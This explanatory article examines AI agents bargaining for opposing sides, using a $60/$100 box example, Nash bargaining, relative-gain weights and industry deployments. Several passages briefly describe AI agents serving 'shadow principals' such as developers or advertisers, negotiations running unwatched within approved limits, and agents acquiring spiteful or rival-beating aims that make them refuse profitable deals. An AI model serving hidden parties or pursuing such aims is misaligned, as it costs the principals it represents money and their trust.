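# AI Agents Bargaining for Opposing Sides: When One Side's Gain Is the Other's Loss

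## What happens when two AI agents bargain for opposing sides?

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes and answers offers for a person or a firm. Some of this software trades bids by fixed rules, and some runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can haggle in ordinary sentences. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* describes a framework by the negotiation scholars Jared Curhan and Jonathan Gratch, in which AI can coach a negotiator, support the team, mediate between the parties, or do the bargaining itself. The software makes the offers only in the last role. When both sides use AI this way, two AI systems settle the price that one side pays the other.

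When software bargains for a person or firm, that person or firm is the principal and the software is its agent. The counterparty is the principal on the other side, together with its agent. Economists have long used "principal" and "agent" whenever one party acts for another, and have long worried that the agent will serve some interest besides the principal's. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, extend this concern to AI systems, which may act for a user but also reflect the aims of their developer, a platform or advertisers. They call these other parties "shadow principals".

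Suppose a supplier can make and deliver a box of machine parts for $60, and the box is worth $100 to a manufacturer. The supplier loses money at any price under $60, so $60 is its reservation price, the lowest price it would take. The manufacturer's reservation price, the highest it would pay, is $100. A deal creates a surplus of $40, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price only divides this surplus, while other terms, such as quantity or delivery date, can change its size. At $80 each side gains $20. At $95 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5. If the two cannot agree, they are left with their disagreement outcome, which is what each side has without a deal. In this case the supplier does not make the box, the manufacturer keeps its money, and neither gains anything.

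When the supplier's agent talks the price up from $80 to $85, the extra $5 comes directly from the manufacturer, and the agent needs only the manufacturer's agreement. A firm that wins a rival's customers also costs the rival money, but only because customers choose to switch, and they usually get something better by switching.

### One negotiation, from mandate to deal

Before the first offer, each principal gives its agent a mandate, which is a set of instructions and limits. The mandate can come from an interview. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's model Claude asked 69 employees what they would buy and sell, and at what prices, before agents traded the goods for them. With a language model, the mandate is mostly a prompt, meaning written instructions, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) treats the two as the same thing. Commercial systems add firmer limits.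 Pactum, which sells negotiating software to large buyers, has its customers set price thresholds, ranges for the other terms and a strategy before any conversation with a supplier begins, according to its marketing material *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026).

In the example, the supplier might tell its agent to sell the box today, start with a high price and accept no less than $60. The manufacturer tells its agent to pay no more than $100. Neither agent knows the other's limit, and each has good reason to keep its own secret. If the manufacturer's agent learned that the supplier would accept $60, it would have little reason to offer $80.

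The seller's agent opens at $95, and the buyer's agent answers with $65. Either price would leave both the buyer and the seller better off than no deal, so the agents are bargaining only over the $30 difference. The seller's agent comes down to $88, mentioning the price of steel, and the buyer's agent goes up to $74 after mentioning another supplier. The seller's agent then proposes $80, and the buyer's agent accepts.

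Negotiations between opposing AI agents tend to be short. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 of them, in which a buyer who knew more than the seller about demand bargained over a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, after just under three rounds on average.

An agent should accept an offer within its mandate if it doesn't expect a better one from another round. It should walk away if the counterparty's final offer is beyond its limit. If the two agents in the example had held at $95 and $65 until time ran out, they would have lost a $40 surplus that both mandates allowed them to share. Agents can also accept a deal that is worse than none, and weaker language models often do. In Liang and Xu's tests, the least capable class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, even though the prompts contained the formulas for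 computing profit. The figure was 0.6% for the middle class and zero for the most capable. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards that firms use in practice, such as cost databases, rules for escalating a case and final human approval. The 19.2% figure therefore shows how the weaker models perform with only a prompt to constrain them and doesn't estimate how often firms lose money this way.

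How much of the negotiation a person sees depends on the firm. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025), based on more than six years of research at large companies, describes a gradual handover from people to AI. At first the AI only drafts and advises. In semi-autonomous use, it can adjust prices within set limits, but people still make the critical decisions. At the shipping company Maersk, for example, a human expert approves the final agreement. In fully autonomous use, the AI handles the whole negotiation. Revilla and Saenz cite Walmart, whose system negotiates the restocking of frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval.

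If a person only approves the final deal, the offers and concessions that led to it still go unwatched. Someone at the supplier's office who reads "agreed at $72" can check that $72 is more than $60, but can't tell from that figure that the manufacturer might have gone to $90. Referring difficult cases to a person leaves the same gap. Pactum says its agents hand a negotiation to a human buyer as soon as it leaves the approved limits, but a poor price within those limits doesn't trigger a handoff. People also have little time to follow the negotiations as they happen, since Pactum advertises up to 10,000 at once and a fastest deal of 87 seconds.

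### Why $80?

Any price between $60 and $100 is better for both sides than no deal, so the two reservation prices do not determine what the price should be. The mathematician John Nash gave the classic answer in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. In his solution, two parties in equal positions evenly split what they gain by making a deal.

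Nash started from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. The bargainers never accept terms when other available terms would be better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. Removing agreements they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice. Nash counted the disagreement outcome as zero for each side and proved that only one agreement meets these conditions, the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

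At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the quantity to maximise is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). At $80 it is 20 × 20, or 400. At $70 it is 10 × 30, or 300, as it is at $90. When the parties can pay each other in money, and the value each places on an extra dollar stays about the same across the range, the rule gives what Nash described as "each bargainer getting the same money profit".

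The disagreement outcome can affect the price even when the box and the agents' skill stay the same. If the supplier has a standing offer of $70 from another customer, it can earn $10 without the manufacturer. Its reservation price rises to $70, which leaves only $30 of gain over no deal to divide, and the price under an even split rises to $85.

Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences, but the agents in the example have secret limits and may differ in skill, so they won't necessarily agree on $80. The even split is useful mainly as a benchmark. If the agents agree on $90, the seller's side has done better than it would have if the bargainers were equal.

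### What is in use in 2026

The best-known case is Walmart, which has more than 100,000 suppliers. Around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues), which Walmart managers co-wrote, explains that hiring enough buyers to negotiate with these small suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. Walmart instead used a chatbot from Pactum, whose founders had built it for the "long tail", the many contracts too small to occupy a negotiating team. The chatbot negotiated with people on the suppliers' side. Walmart still uses Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts (Procurement Magazine, 2026). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) names Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone as other large users whose AI-negotiated terms are binding.

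The figures for Walmart's gains come from Pactum, which sells the software. One of Pactum's founders told Fortune (2021) that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each supplier deal. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's later claim of an average saving of 3% from negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at the same time. To the extent that such a saving comes from lower prices, the suppliers' revenue falls by the same amount.

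Most suppliers reportedly preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. Fox Business puts the share at roughly 75%, Pactum's *Capture savings* at 82% for one campaign on payment terms, and the company's 2026 marketing at 85%. These figures measure how pleasant suppliers found the process. A supplier who previously got no negotiation at all may well like a quick and courteous one, but could still have received the smaller share of the surplus.

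Consumers have agents too, but these mostly shop without haggling. On October 21, 2026 Walmart announced a gateway through which assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse can search its products and complete purchases. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* adds that from November customers would be able to authorise individual agents under a simple mandate, either capping their spending or approving each purchase. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) points out that the retailer decides whether to give an agent access at all. Amazon has tried to keep outside shopping agents off its site. Some consumer tools do bargain. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace.

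In most of these cases, one side has an agent and the other has a person, a price list or a website. Choudary (2026), in *Agents*, a series on how AI agents may reorganise markets, calls this "a lopsided agent economy", in which a shopper's agent works from catalogues and product feeds, and a company's purchasing agent works from ordinary quotations and bids.

The most detailed numbers on how often both sides have agents come from Keelvar, whose software runs sourcing events, in which a buyer invites several suppliers to bid for an order. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* (Holland, 2026) is by Keelvar's founder and chief executive, so these are a vendor's own data. Buyers' agents run about 90% of the events on the platform. Suppliers' agents first took part as well in December 2025, in 74 events. In July 2026, there were 1,420 events with agents on both sides, about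 8% of that month's total. July was unusual, with nearly three times as many as June. Holland prefers the three-month average of almost 670 a month, which is roughly 4% of all events.

Even that figure overstates how often two agents bargain, because it includes events in which only one supplier answers through software and the rest type their bids by hand. The suppliers' agents also do little haggling. A supplier encodes its pricing rules once, and the agent then computes a bid for each request and revises it after automated feedback, such as the bid's rank. This works for freight, parcels and packaging reorders, where a price follows from a formula, and Holland doubts that language models can do without such structured data. When several suppliers bid, competition among them also replaces much of the argument that would occur between one buyer and one seller.

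Holland, who sells the software for machine-to-machine events, expects them to pass half of the platform's total by the end of 2027. For now, open haggling between two language-model agents that each have a secret limit and a principal's money at stake is much easier to find in experiments than in commerce.

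## When is one side's gain really the other side's loss?

A negotiation is constant-sum if the two sides' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they agree, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Either way, one side can gain only what the other gives up. People often call any haggling over a price "zero-sum". In the example, the term fits the supplier and manufacturer's choice between one price and another, but not their choice between a deal and no deal. It also doesn't tell us whether the supplier minds the manufacturer making money, which depends on what the supplier wants and can't be inferred from the surplus.

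### The price and the deal

Once both agents are sure to sign and only the price is left to settle, their payoffs add up to $40 at every price. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) called this the "distributional" aspect of bargaining, in which "more for one means less for the other". He distinguished it from the search for changes that benefit both sides, such as an insurer offering a client cash instead of repairing the car, which may cost the insurer less and suit the client better.

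If the agents fail to agree, though, the total is $0, so the negotiation as a whole is not constant-sum. Schelling's distributional cases all have this feature. In one of them, two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Whichever driver backs up loses time that the other saves, but both would much rather back up than collide.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling applied the same reasoning to war. He thought completely opposed interests were a special case, which would arise in "a war of complete extermination, otherwise not even in war". The idea was less obvious than he had supposed. In a preface written twenty years later, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who had always thought conflict and common interest were separable. They aren't separable in the sale of the box. Accepting an offer of $80 would both create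 $40 and split it, so the manufacturer's agent can't agree to the gain without agreeing to the split.

Some scholars would still call every such gain relative. Miller (2024) argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that "all gains are relative because all goods are divisible". He gives the example of the 1993 agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed. Miller counts the agreement as a relative loss for India because India got less than it wanted, and he treats any goodwill that followed as a separate "dividend".

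The disagreement is mostly about the baseline. The supplier that sells at $80 has lost $20 compared with the $100 it wanted, but it has also gained $20 compared with not making the parts. An agent deciding whether to sign needs to compare the deal with no deal. A "relative" gain in Miller's sense is only a share of something fixed, and two bargainers can compete for shares without either one caring how rich the other becomes.

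### When the other side's gain counts as a loss

Suppose the agents have signed a deal at $80, and the supplier then learns that the box was worth $150 to the manufacturer, not the $100 it had assumed. The supplier's gain is still $20, but the manufacturer's is now $70. The supplier may wish it had asked for more, but if it has an own-payoff aim, meaning that it wants as much as possible for itself whatever the other side gets, the sale is worth the same to it as before. If it has a relative aim, it counts the manufacturer's gain as a loss, so the news makes it worse off even though its own gain hasn't changed.

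A single number can express how strong such an aim is:

relative payoff = own gain − α × the other side's gain

The relative weight, α, is how much of its own gain a bargainer would give up to reduce the other side's gain by one unit. At α = 0, it cares only about its own gain. At α = 1, it cares only about the difference between the two gains, so it would pay a dollar to cost the other side slightly more than a dollar. A bargainer that welcomes the other side's gain has a negative α.

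| Outcome | Supplier's gain (its payoff at α = 0) | Manufacturer's gain | Total gain | Supplier's payoff at α = 0.3 | Supplier's payoff at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $95 | $35 | $5 | $40 | $33.50 | $30 |
| Deal at $80 | $20 | $20 | $40 | $14 | $0 |
| Deal at $65 | $5 | $35 | $40 | −$5.50 | −$30 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A supplier with any of these three aims would rather have $95 than $80, and $80 than $65. With a fixed surplus, the manufacturer's gain is always $40 minus the supplier's, so the relative payoff is (1 + α) × own gain − 40α, which rises with the supplier's own gain for any α ≥ 0. People probably confuse greed and rivalry so easily because a seller that wants money and a seller that wants to win will both push the price up. The two choose differently only when the alternative is no deal. At $65, the own-payoff seller takes its $5, and the other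 two would rather walk away.

The table also shows that the whole negotiation would be zero-sum if both sides had α = 1. At $65, the supplier's payoff would be −$30 and the manufacturer's +$30, and the two payoffs would also sum to zero at every other price and with no deal. The two sides would have nothing to gain together, and no price would be strictly better for both than walking away. With α = 0.3 on both sides, a deal is still worth $28 in total at any price.

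Schelling uses "winning" to mean gaining by the standards of one's own value system, "not winning relative to one's adversary". A value system could include a dislike of the adversary's profit, but anyone who claims that it does has to show it.

There is some evidence that people care how their payoff compares with the other side's. Lehmann (2001), in *The impact of altruism and envy on competitive behavior and satisfaction*, argues that a model of a competitor should include the other party's payoff, and found in a sample of 200 that relative payoffs played a critical role in satisfaction. But a sales manager's satisfaction can differ from the company's interest. The manager may hate selling at $65 to a buyer who would have paid $100, even though the sale makes the company $5 richer. An α above zero is in the company's own interest only if the manufacturer's gain eventually costs the company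 money.

### Selling to a rival

One side's gain can hurt the other if the two companies compete. Suppose the supplier also makes finished machines and sells them to the same customers as the manufacturer. The manufacturer may use the money it gains from the deal on the box to lower its prices or build a better model, and so take some of the supplier's customers. If the supplier estimates that each $1 the manufacturer gains today will later cost it $0.30 in lost profit, its α is 0.30, even if nobody at the supplier feels any hostility.

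The middle rows of the table now correspond to actual dollar amounts. At $80 the supplier earns $20 on the sale and later loses 0.30 × $20, or $6, which leaves $14. At $65 it earns $5 and later loses 0.30 × $35, or $10.50, so it ends up $5.50 poorer even though its accounts show a profit on the sale. An agent instructed to accept no less than $60 would have agreed to that price. Each dollar of price is also worth $1.30 to this supplier, since lowering the price from $80 to $75 costs it $5 immediately and another $1.50 later.

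α covers only the harm that grows with the rival's gain, so a fixed loss from the deal doesn't belong in it. Suppose a firm licenses a patent to a competitor, which can then make a product it couldn't make before. The patent owner loses customers worth $3 million in profit, whether the fee is $4 million or $8 million. That loss is a cost of doing the deal, so it belongs in the owner's reservation price, and the owner should refuse any fee under $3 million.

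The harm can grow in that way when the rival is short of cash, because it could use a cheap licence to pay for a factory it couldn't otherwise afford. A rich rival would have built the factory anyway if it was worth building, so an extra million dollars changes little. The harm can also grow when the owner charges a royalty on each unit, because a lower royalty makes each unit cheaper to produce and gives even a rich rival a reason to cut its prices. A firm that includes the same lost customers in both its reservation price and its α counts them twice, and may refuse a profitable licence.

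The rival's alternatives also matter, because the formula uses the rival's gain over having no deal. If another company would sell the manufacturer the same box for $85, then buying at $80 gains it $5 instead of $20. The later harm to the supplier falls from $6 to $1.50, because if the supplier refused to sell, the manufacturer would still get the box and pay only $5 more.

An ordinary supplier doesn't need this arithmetic because it doesn't compete with its buyer for customers. If a supplier makes parts and a manufacturer makes machines, the manufacturer's gain goes to its shareholders, its staff or a new building, and α is about zero. α could be slightly negative, since a manufacturer that does well will order more parts, or positive if the manufacturer is saving up to make the parts itself. But a retailer negotiating the price of shopping trolleys has no plans to make them, and neither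 side has a financial reason to care what the other earns from the deal.

### States that fear each other's gains

Scholars of international relations argued for years, in effect, about whether states have an α above zero. Liberal institutionalists thought that international institutions could help states cooperate even though no world government enforces their agreements, while realists stressed power and survival. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco, 1988) defended the realists and argued that the institutionalists had misread them. In Grieco's view, a state with nobody to protect it has to worry about more than cheating. Even an honest deal could make its partner stronger, so the state will turn down a deal that would bring it large gains if the partner stands to gain more.

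Grieco expressed a state's utility as its own payoff minus *k* times the gap between its partner's payoff and its own. Here *k* measures how sensitive the state is to gaps, and Grieco held that it is always above zero, even between allies. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applied the formula to a deal that gives one state 25 units and its partner 60, a gap of 35. With *k* at 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is barely above zero, so it accepts. Under Grieco's verbal rule, however, a state refuses when its partner gains more, so it would reject the same deal.

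Grieco's formula equals (1 + *k*) times the state's own payoff minus *k* times the partner's. Dividing by 1 + *k* doesn't change which deals the state accepts, and it gives α = *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 0.7 is an α of about 0.41, and a *k* of 1 is an α of 0.5. The rule he states in words corresponds to α = 1, which the formula approaches only as *k* grows without limit. So the formula describes a state that dislikes its partner's gains, which is much easier to believe than the state in his prose, which cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

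Lieshout also complains that Grieco left out the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Two small companies threatened by a large one could have the same reason to share a patent on lopsided terms.

Earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991) changed the debate with *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, which uses a game-theoretic model to derive a state's concern for relative gains from the constraints it faces. A state that cares only about its own welfare will behave as if it minded a partner's gain when the partner can later use that gain to harm it. The concern disappears if the partner can't do so, even though the state's preferences haven't changed. Miller compares this to how economists assume that a firm maximises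 profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and explain its different behaviour by the market it is in.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains can block a deal that would benefit both sides only if two conditions hold. First, the states must be unable to commit themselves not to use their gains to extract more later. Retaliation, the usual remedy for broken promises, may not help because the state that fell behind may have become too weak to retaliate. Second, the states must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Fearon complained that advocates of the relative-gains argument had never explained when this second condition should hold, since a side that is gaining too much could be given less. He allowed one possible exception, in which very cautious states are so unsure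 who will gain that they prefer no agreement to any division.

Fearon also warned against confusing this problem with hard bargaining. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon's explanation doesn't assume that either side wanted to do better than the other. A trade agreement lasts a long time, so a slightly better share of it is worth a lot, and a side that cares only about its own payoff will put up with a costly delay to get one.

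The other main dispute is over the number of parties. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but found that the effect weakens with more than two. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal replied in a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), with a further proof that his result doesn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contends that the result still rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

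### From states to firms

Powell's argument applies best to commerce because it starts from a party that wants only its own welfare, and economics usually assumes that a firm wants only profit. The supplier's α of 0.30 stands for a later loss of profit, so it should be estimated for a particular counterparty and revised when the facts change. Grieco's claim that the coefficient is above zero even among allies has much less support in commerce. A state may fear conquest by a former partner, but a company buying trolleys can enforce the contract in court, and some of its shareholders may also own shares in the trolley maker.

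Snidal's point about numbers has a simple market version that doesn't depend on the model Mosher disputes. Suppose each $1 the manufacturer gains lets it take a total of $0.30 in profit from its competitors. If the supplier is the only competitor, it loses the whole $0.30. If it is one of six competitors of equal size, it loses $0.05, and it makes $3.25 on the sale at $65 instead of losing $5.50. The supplier's share of the harm depends on how many close competitors the manufacturer has. If the supplier's machine is nearly identical to the manufacturer's and the other five make something different, most of the harm will still fall on the supplier.

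Fearon's conditions apply only partly to firms. Firms can commit to some things that states can't. A patent licence, for example, can limit the products in which the licensee may use the invention. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or sharing out customers, so the manufacturer can't lawfully promise to leave the supplier's customers alone, and the two firms face the same commitment problem as two states. Firms can divide the gains more easily than states can, because money is easy to divide. Raising the price of the box from $65 to $80 turns the rival supplier's loss of $5.50 into a profit of $14 and still leaves the manufacturer better off. Rivalry this strong therefore gives the supplier a reason to charge more, but seldom to refuse to sell.

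It therefore makes sense to set α separately for each counterparty, starting from zero. A supplier that gave its agent an α of 0.30 for every customer would turn away ordinary buyers who offer $65 and forgo $5 each time. An agent that picked up the same weight in training, or from a contest that ranked it against other agents, would cost its principal just as much.

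## What changes when an agent aims to beat the other side?

When the surplus is fixed, an agent that aims to beat the other side still ranks prices the same way. The aim affects only the point at which it walks away. For the box that costs the supplier $60 and is worth $100 to the manufacturer, simple algebra shows how far this aim moves each side's limit, how that affects the price, and when it prevents a deal.

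### Where each side walks away

Let *x* be the buyer's share of the $40 surplus. The seller's share is then 1 − *x*, and the price is 100 − 40*x*. A buyer with relative weight α_b has a relative payoff of

40 × [*x* − α_b(1 − *x*)]

from a deal and zero from no deal. It accepts when *x* is at least α_b(1 − *x*), which rearranges to

*x* ≥ α_b / (1 + α_b)

The seller accepts when its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least α_s times the buyer's share, which gives

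*x* ≤ 1 / (1 + α_s)

At α_b = 0 the buyer accepts any positive share, so it will pay up to $100. At α_b = 0.5 it needs at least a third of the surplus, or $13.33, so it will pay at most $86.67. At that price the seller gains $26.67. Half of that equals the buyer's own gain, so the buyer's relative payoff is zero. A seller with the same weight also needs a third, so its lowest price rises from $60 to $73.33. If both agents have an α of 0.5, the range of possible prices shrinks from $60–$100 to $73.33–$86.67, even though the seller's cost and the buyer's value for the box have not changed.

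Bolle and Otto reach the same threshold in *Role-dependent Social Preferences*. They add *a* times the other side's income to a bargainer's own, with *a* negative for a spiteful bargainer. Such a bargainer refuses any share below −*a*/(1 − *a*), which equals α/(1 + α) when *a* = −α.

For a deal to exist, the least the buyer will take can't exceed the most the seller will give:

α_b / (1 + α_b) ≤ 1 / (1 + α_s)

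Multiplying out gives α_b + α_b × α_s ≤ 1 + α_b, and so

α_b × α_s ≤ 1

Because the condition is on the product of the two weights, one hostile agent can't rule out a deal by itself. A buyer with an extreme α of 9 would insist on 90% of the surplus, but a seller that cares only about its own payoff would still accept $64, because it makes $4. Two agents with weights of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, well below the limit of 1. If both weights are 1, the only possible price is $80, and neither agent prefers it to no deal. For the product to exceed 1, at least one agent must be willing to give up more than a dollar of its own principal's money to cost the counterparty a dollar.

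So when both sides know the surplus, moderate relative aims leave room for a deal. They do change its price.

### A known willingness to walk away wins money

Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which are now their relative payoffs:

buyer: 40 × (1 + α_b) × [*x* − α_b/(1 + α_b)]

seller: 40 × (1 + α_s) × [1/(1 + α_s) − *x*]

The factors in front don't depend on *x*, so they can't affect which *x* gives the largest product. The remaining part is the product of the distances from *x* to the two walk-away points, which is largest halfway between them. Nash made it a general requirement that the units in which a side measures its payoff shouldn't matter. *Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading* (2014), which applies his solution to phone networks, lists this requirement among his four axioms as invariance to affine transformations.

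| Buyer's α | Seller's α | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $60 | $100 | $80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | $60 | $86.67 | $73.33 |
| 1 | 0 | $60 | $80 | $70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $73.33 | $86.67 | $80 |
| 1 | 1 | $80 | $80 | $80, no better than no deal |
| 2 | 1 | $80 | $73.33 | none |

A buyer with an α of 0.5 facing an own-payoff seller pays $73.33 instead of $80. Its principal gains $6.67 because the seller knows the buyer's threat to leave is real, though the buyer never has to carry it out. Bolle and Otto make the same point about spiteful players under Nash bargaining. If the seller's agent also has an α of 0.5, the price returns to $80 and both principals earn what they would have earned with own-payoff agents. But the range of prices both agents would accept shrinks from $40 to $13.33, which leaves less room for error.

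Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, models the sequence of offers that leads to a price, which Nash's solution leaves out. The two sides take turns proposing a split, and each round of delay reduces what they are splitting to a fraction δ of its previous value. A malicious bargainer also gets a bonus, κ, in every round in which the other side has received nothing. Unlike α, this bonus builds up with delay.

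Suppose δ is 0.9 and the supplier proposes first. Without malice it gets 1/(1 + δ), or 52.6% of the surplus, at a price of about $81. Now let the manufacturer's agent value each round in which the supplier gets nothing at $2, which is a κ of 0.05. The supplier's share becomes

(1 − δ − κ) / (1 − δ²) = 0.05 / 0.19

or 26.3%, and the price drops to about $70.50. The agents still agree at once, but the supplier has to compensate the other side for giving up the pleasure of making it wait. If both bargainers are equally malicious, their shares come out closer to even than with no malice at all. With a bonus of $1.60 a round on each side, the price is about $80.20.

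Guha proves that the two sides agree only if their bonuses add up to less than 1 − δ, which here means $4 a round. If the bonuses totaled $4 a round, refusing forever would be worth 4/(1 − 0.9), or $40, to the two sides together. That is the whole surplus, so they would gain nothing from a deal.

Bolle and Otto tested this kind of reasoning against experiments with people, with mixed results. In a 1991 experiment by Binmore and colleagues, pairs divided a sum while one of them had a much better fallback than the other. Bolle and Otto could describe the outcomes rather well by giving the weaker party an α between 0.7 and 1.2 and the stronger party one between 0.2 and 0.7. They then applied the same weights to a 2013 experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich. Self-interest predicted an average share of 60% for the side with the better fallback, the spite model predicted 53%, and the participants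 settled at about 57%. The model also implied that adding a dollar to a side's fallback would raise the amount it received by 54 cents, but the measured increase was 28 cents. Bolle and Otto call that fit unsatisfactory. The midpoint rule is a decent guide to whether a known α raises or lowers the price, but it isn't precise enough to forecast the price to the dollar.

It also assumes that each side can bargain only with the other. Montero, in *Altruism, Spite and Competition in Bargaining Games*, shows that altruism can benefit a bargainer when bargainers compete for partners. In one such game, the most altruistic player earns the most money, although the advantage fades as the players become more patient. For example, a supplier with three interested manufacturers has less reason to concede to the most difficult one.

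### How a profitable deal is lost

Outside options that both agents know about narrow the range of acceptable prices, but don't by themselves eliminate it. If both agents know that the supplier has a standing offer of $70, there is $30 left to divide. Agents with weights of 0.5 each want at least a third of that, so the range is $80 to $90. Bolle and Otto's formula for a spiteful bargainer's walk-away point with outside options implies the same result in general. Each side wants its outside option plus its fraction of the remaining surplus, and a deal is possible whenever α_b × α_s is at most 1.

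The trouble starts when one side doesn't know the other's best alternative. Suppose the other customer has offered the supplier $88, but the manufacturer's agent still believes that the supplier could do no better than its cost of $60. Any price between $88 and $100 would leave both sides better off, with a surplus of $12 to divide. The supplier's agent makes a final offer of $92.

An own-payoff buyer accepts, because it gains $8. A buyer with an α of 0.5 thinks the supplier is making $32 on the sale, so it values the deal at 8 − 0.5 × 32, or −$8, and refuses. The supplier then sells to the other customer for $88. The refusal costs the manufacturer $8 and the supplier $4. It was a mistake even under the relative aim, because the deal would have earned the supplier only $4 more than selling to the other customer would, making its true value to the buyer 8 − 0.5 × 4, or $6.

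Telling the buyer about the $88 offer may not help. A supplier without an offer would also gain by claiming to have one, so the buyer's agent has good reason to doubt the claim.

The main practical difference between the two aims is that an agent with a relative aim has to estimate the counterparty's profit, which the counterparty has every reason to hide. If it overestimates that profit, it can turn down a good deal. An own-payoff agent can judge a final offer just by comparing the price with its principal's reservation price, which it knows.

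Bargainers who care only about their own payoff can also lose deals because of private information, so we shouldn't attribute every lost deal to an agent's aim to beat the other side. Rivero Wildemauwe (2023), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, studies a seller who must set one price without knowing what the buyer would pay. Even when every possible trade is worthwhile and both sides want only money, buyers with low valuations are shut out in some equilibria (outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy).

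A relative aim can make this worse. Suppose the supplier's agent must name one final price, and the box is equally likely to be worth $100 or $82 to the buyer, who wants only money. If the agent asks for $82, it always sells and earns $22. If it asks for $100, it earns $40 half the time, an average of $20. An own-payoff agent therefore asks for $82. But a buyer who values the box at $100 would then keep $18, which an agent with an α of 0.5 counts as a loss of $9. This happens half the time, so the agent's average relative payoff from asking $82 is $22 − $4.50, or $17.50. That is less than the $20 it gets from asking for $100, so it asks for $100. As a result, it never sells to a buyer who values the box at $82, and it earns its principal $2 less on average.

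Rivero Wildemauwe also gives the traders altruistic preferences, equivalent to a negative α, and finds that only a relatively high degree of altruism restores all the worthwhile trades.

Other models give similar results. *Bargaining with incomplete information* (Konrad and Morath, 2016) studies take-it-or-leave-it offers in a small population where success depends on doing better than others. Responders turn down offers that would pay them more than their outside option. Proposers may make more attractive offers in response, but trade is still less likely than among bargainers who care only about their own payoff, and it can fail even if the responder has no private information. For markets with two traders on each side, *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) gives examples in which no equilibrium with trade exists even though the gains from trade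 are high. These results prove that deals can fail in this way, but how often they fail depends on how large α is and how badly each side misjudges the other, and neither number can be obtained from a model.

Against a real rival, whose profits would later cost the manufacturer customers, refusing a price like $92 can still protect the principal.

### What the counterparty has to believe

The buyer with an α of 0.5 paid $73.33 because the seller knew its α. Suppose that one buyer in five has this α, the other four want only money, and the seller can't tell them apart. The seller makes one final offer. If it asks for $86.67, every buyer accepts and the seller earns $26.67. If it asks for $100, or a cent less, four in five accept and the seller earns $32 on average. It therefore asks for $100, and the buyer with the relative aim refuses and gains nothing. If the seller had recognised this buyer,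 it would have asked for $86.67 and the buyer would have gained $13.33. A hidden α doesn't change the offers an agent receives and only makes it refuse more of them.

Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds a similar long-run result. In the ultimatum game, where one side proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it, evolution eliminates tough responders if the proposer can't directly observe their commitment to reject low offers. But in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, toughness survives and can waste almost the entire surplus.

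In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as "a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences", meaning that the agent wants this for its own sake. They argue that a spiteful agent minds conflict less, because the other side suffers too, and values winning more, because the other side ends up with less. They add that spite doesn't by definition increase the expected harm from conflict. They also consider the objection that removing spite may lead other agents to offer the AI worse deals if they see it as less spiteful. They reply that this can happen only if the change affects what the other agents believe, which they doubt for various reasons.

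A counterparty that can't see α may try to infer it from an agent's demands. *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) models this using data from ultimatum games over $10 in four countries. When the proposer asked for about $5, all 37 responders accepted. At about $6, 82% accepted, and at about $7 or more, 65% did. By the threshold above, a responder who is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the remaining $3 must have an α of 3/7, or about 0.43. A proposer with that α should also have preferred asking for $7 to asking for $6, but most of the proposers in Levine's middle group asked for about $6.

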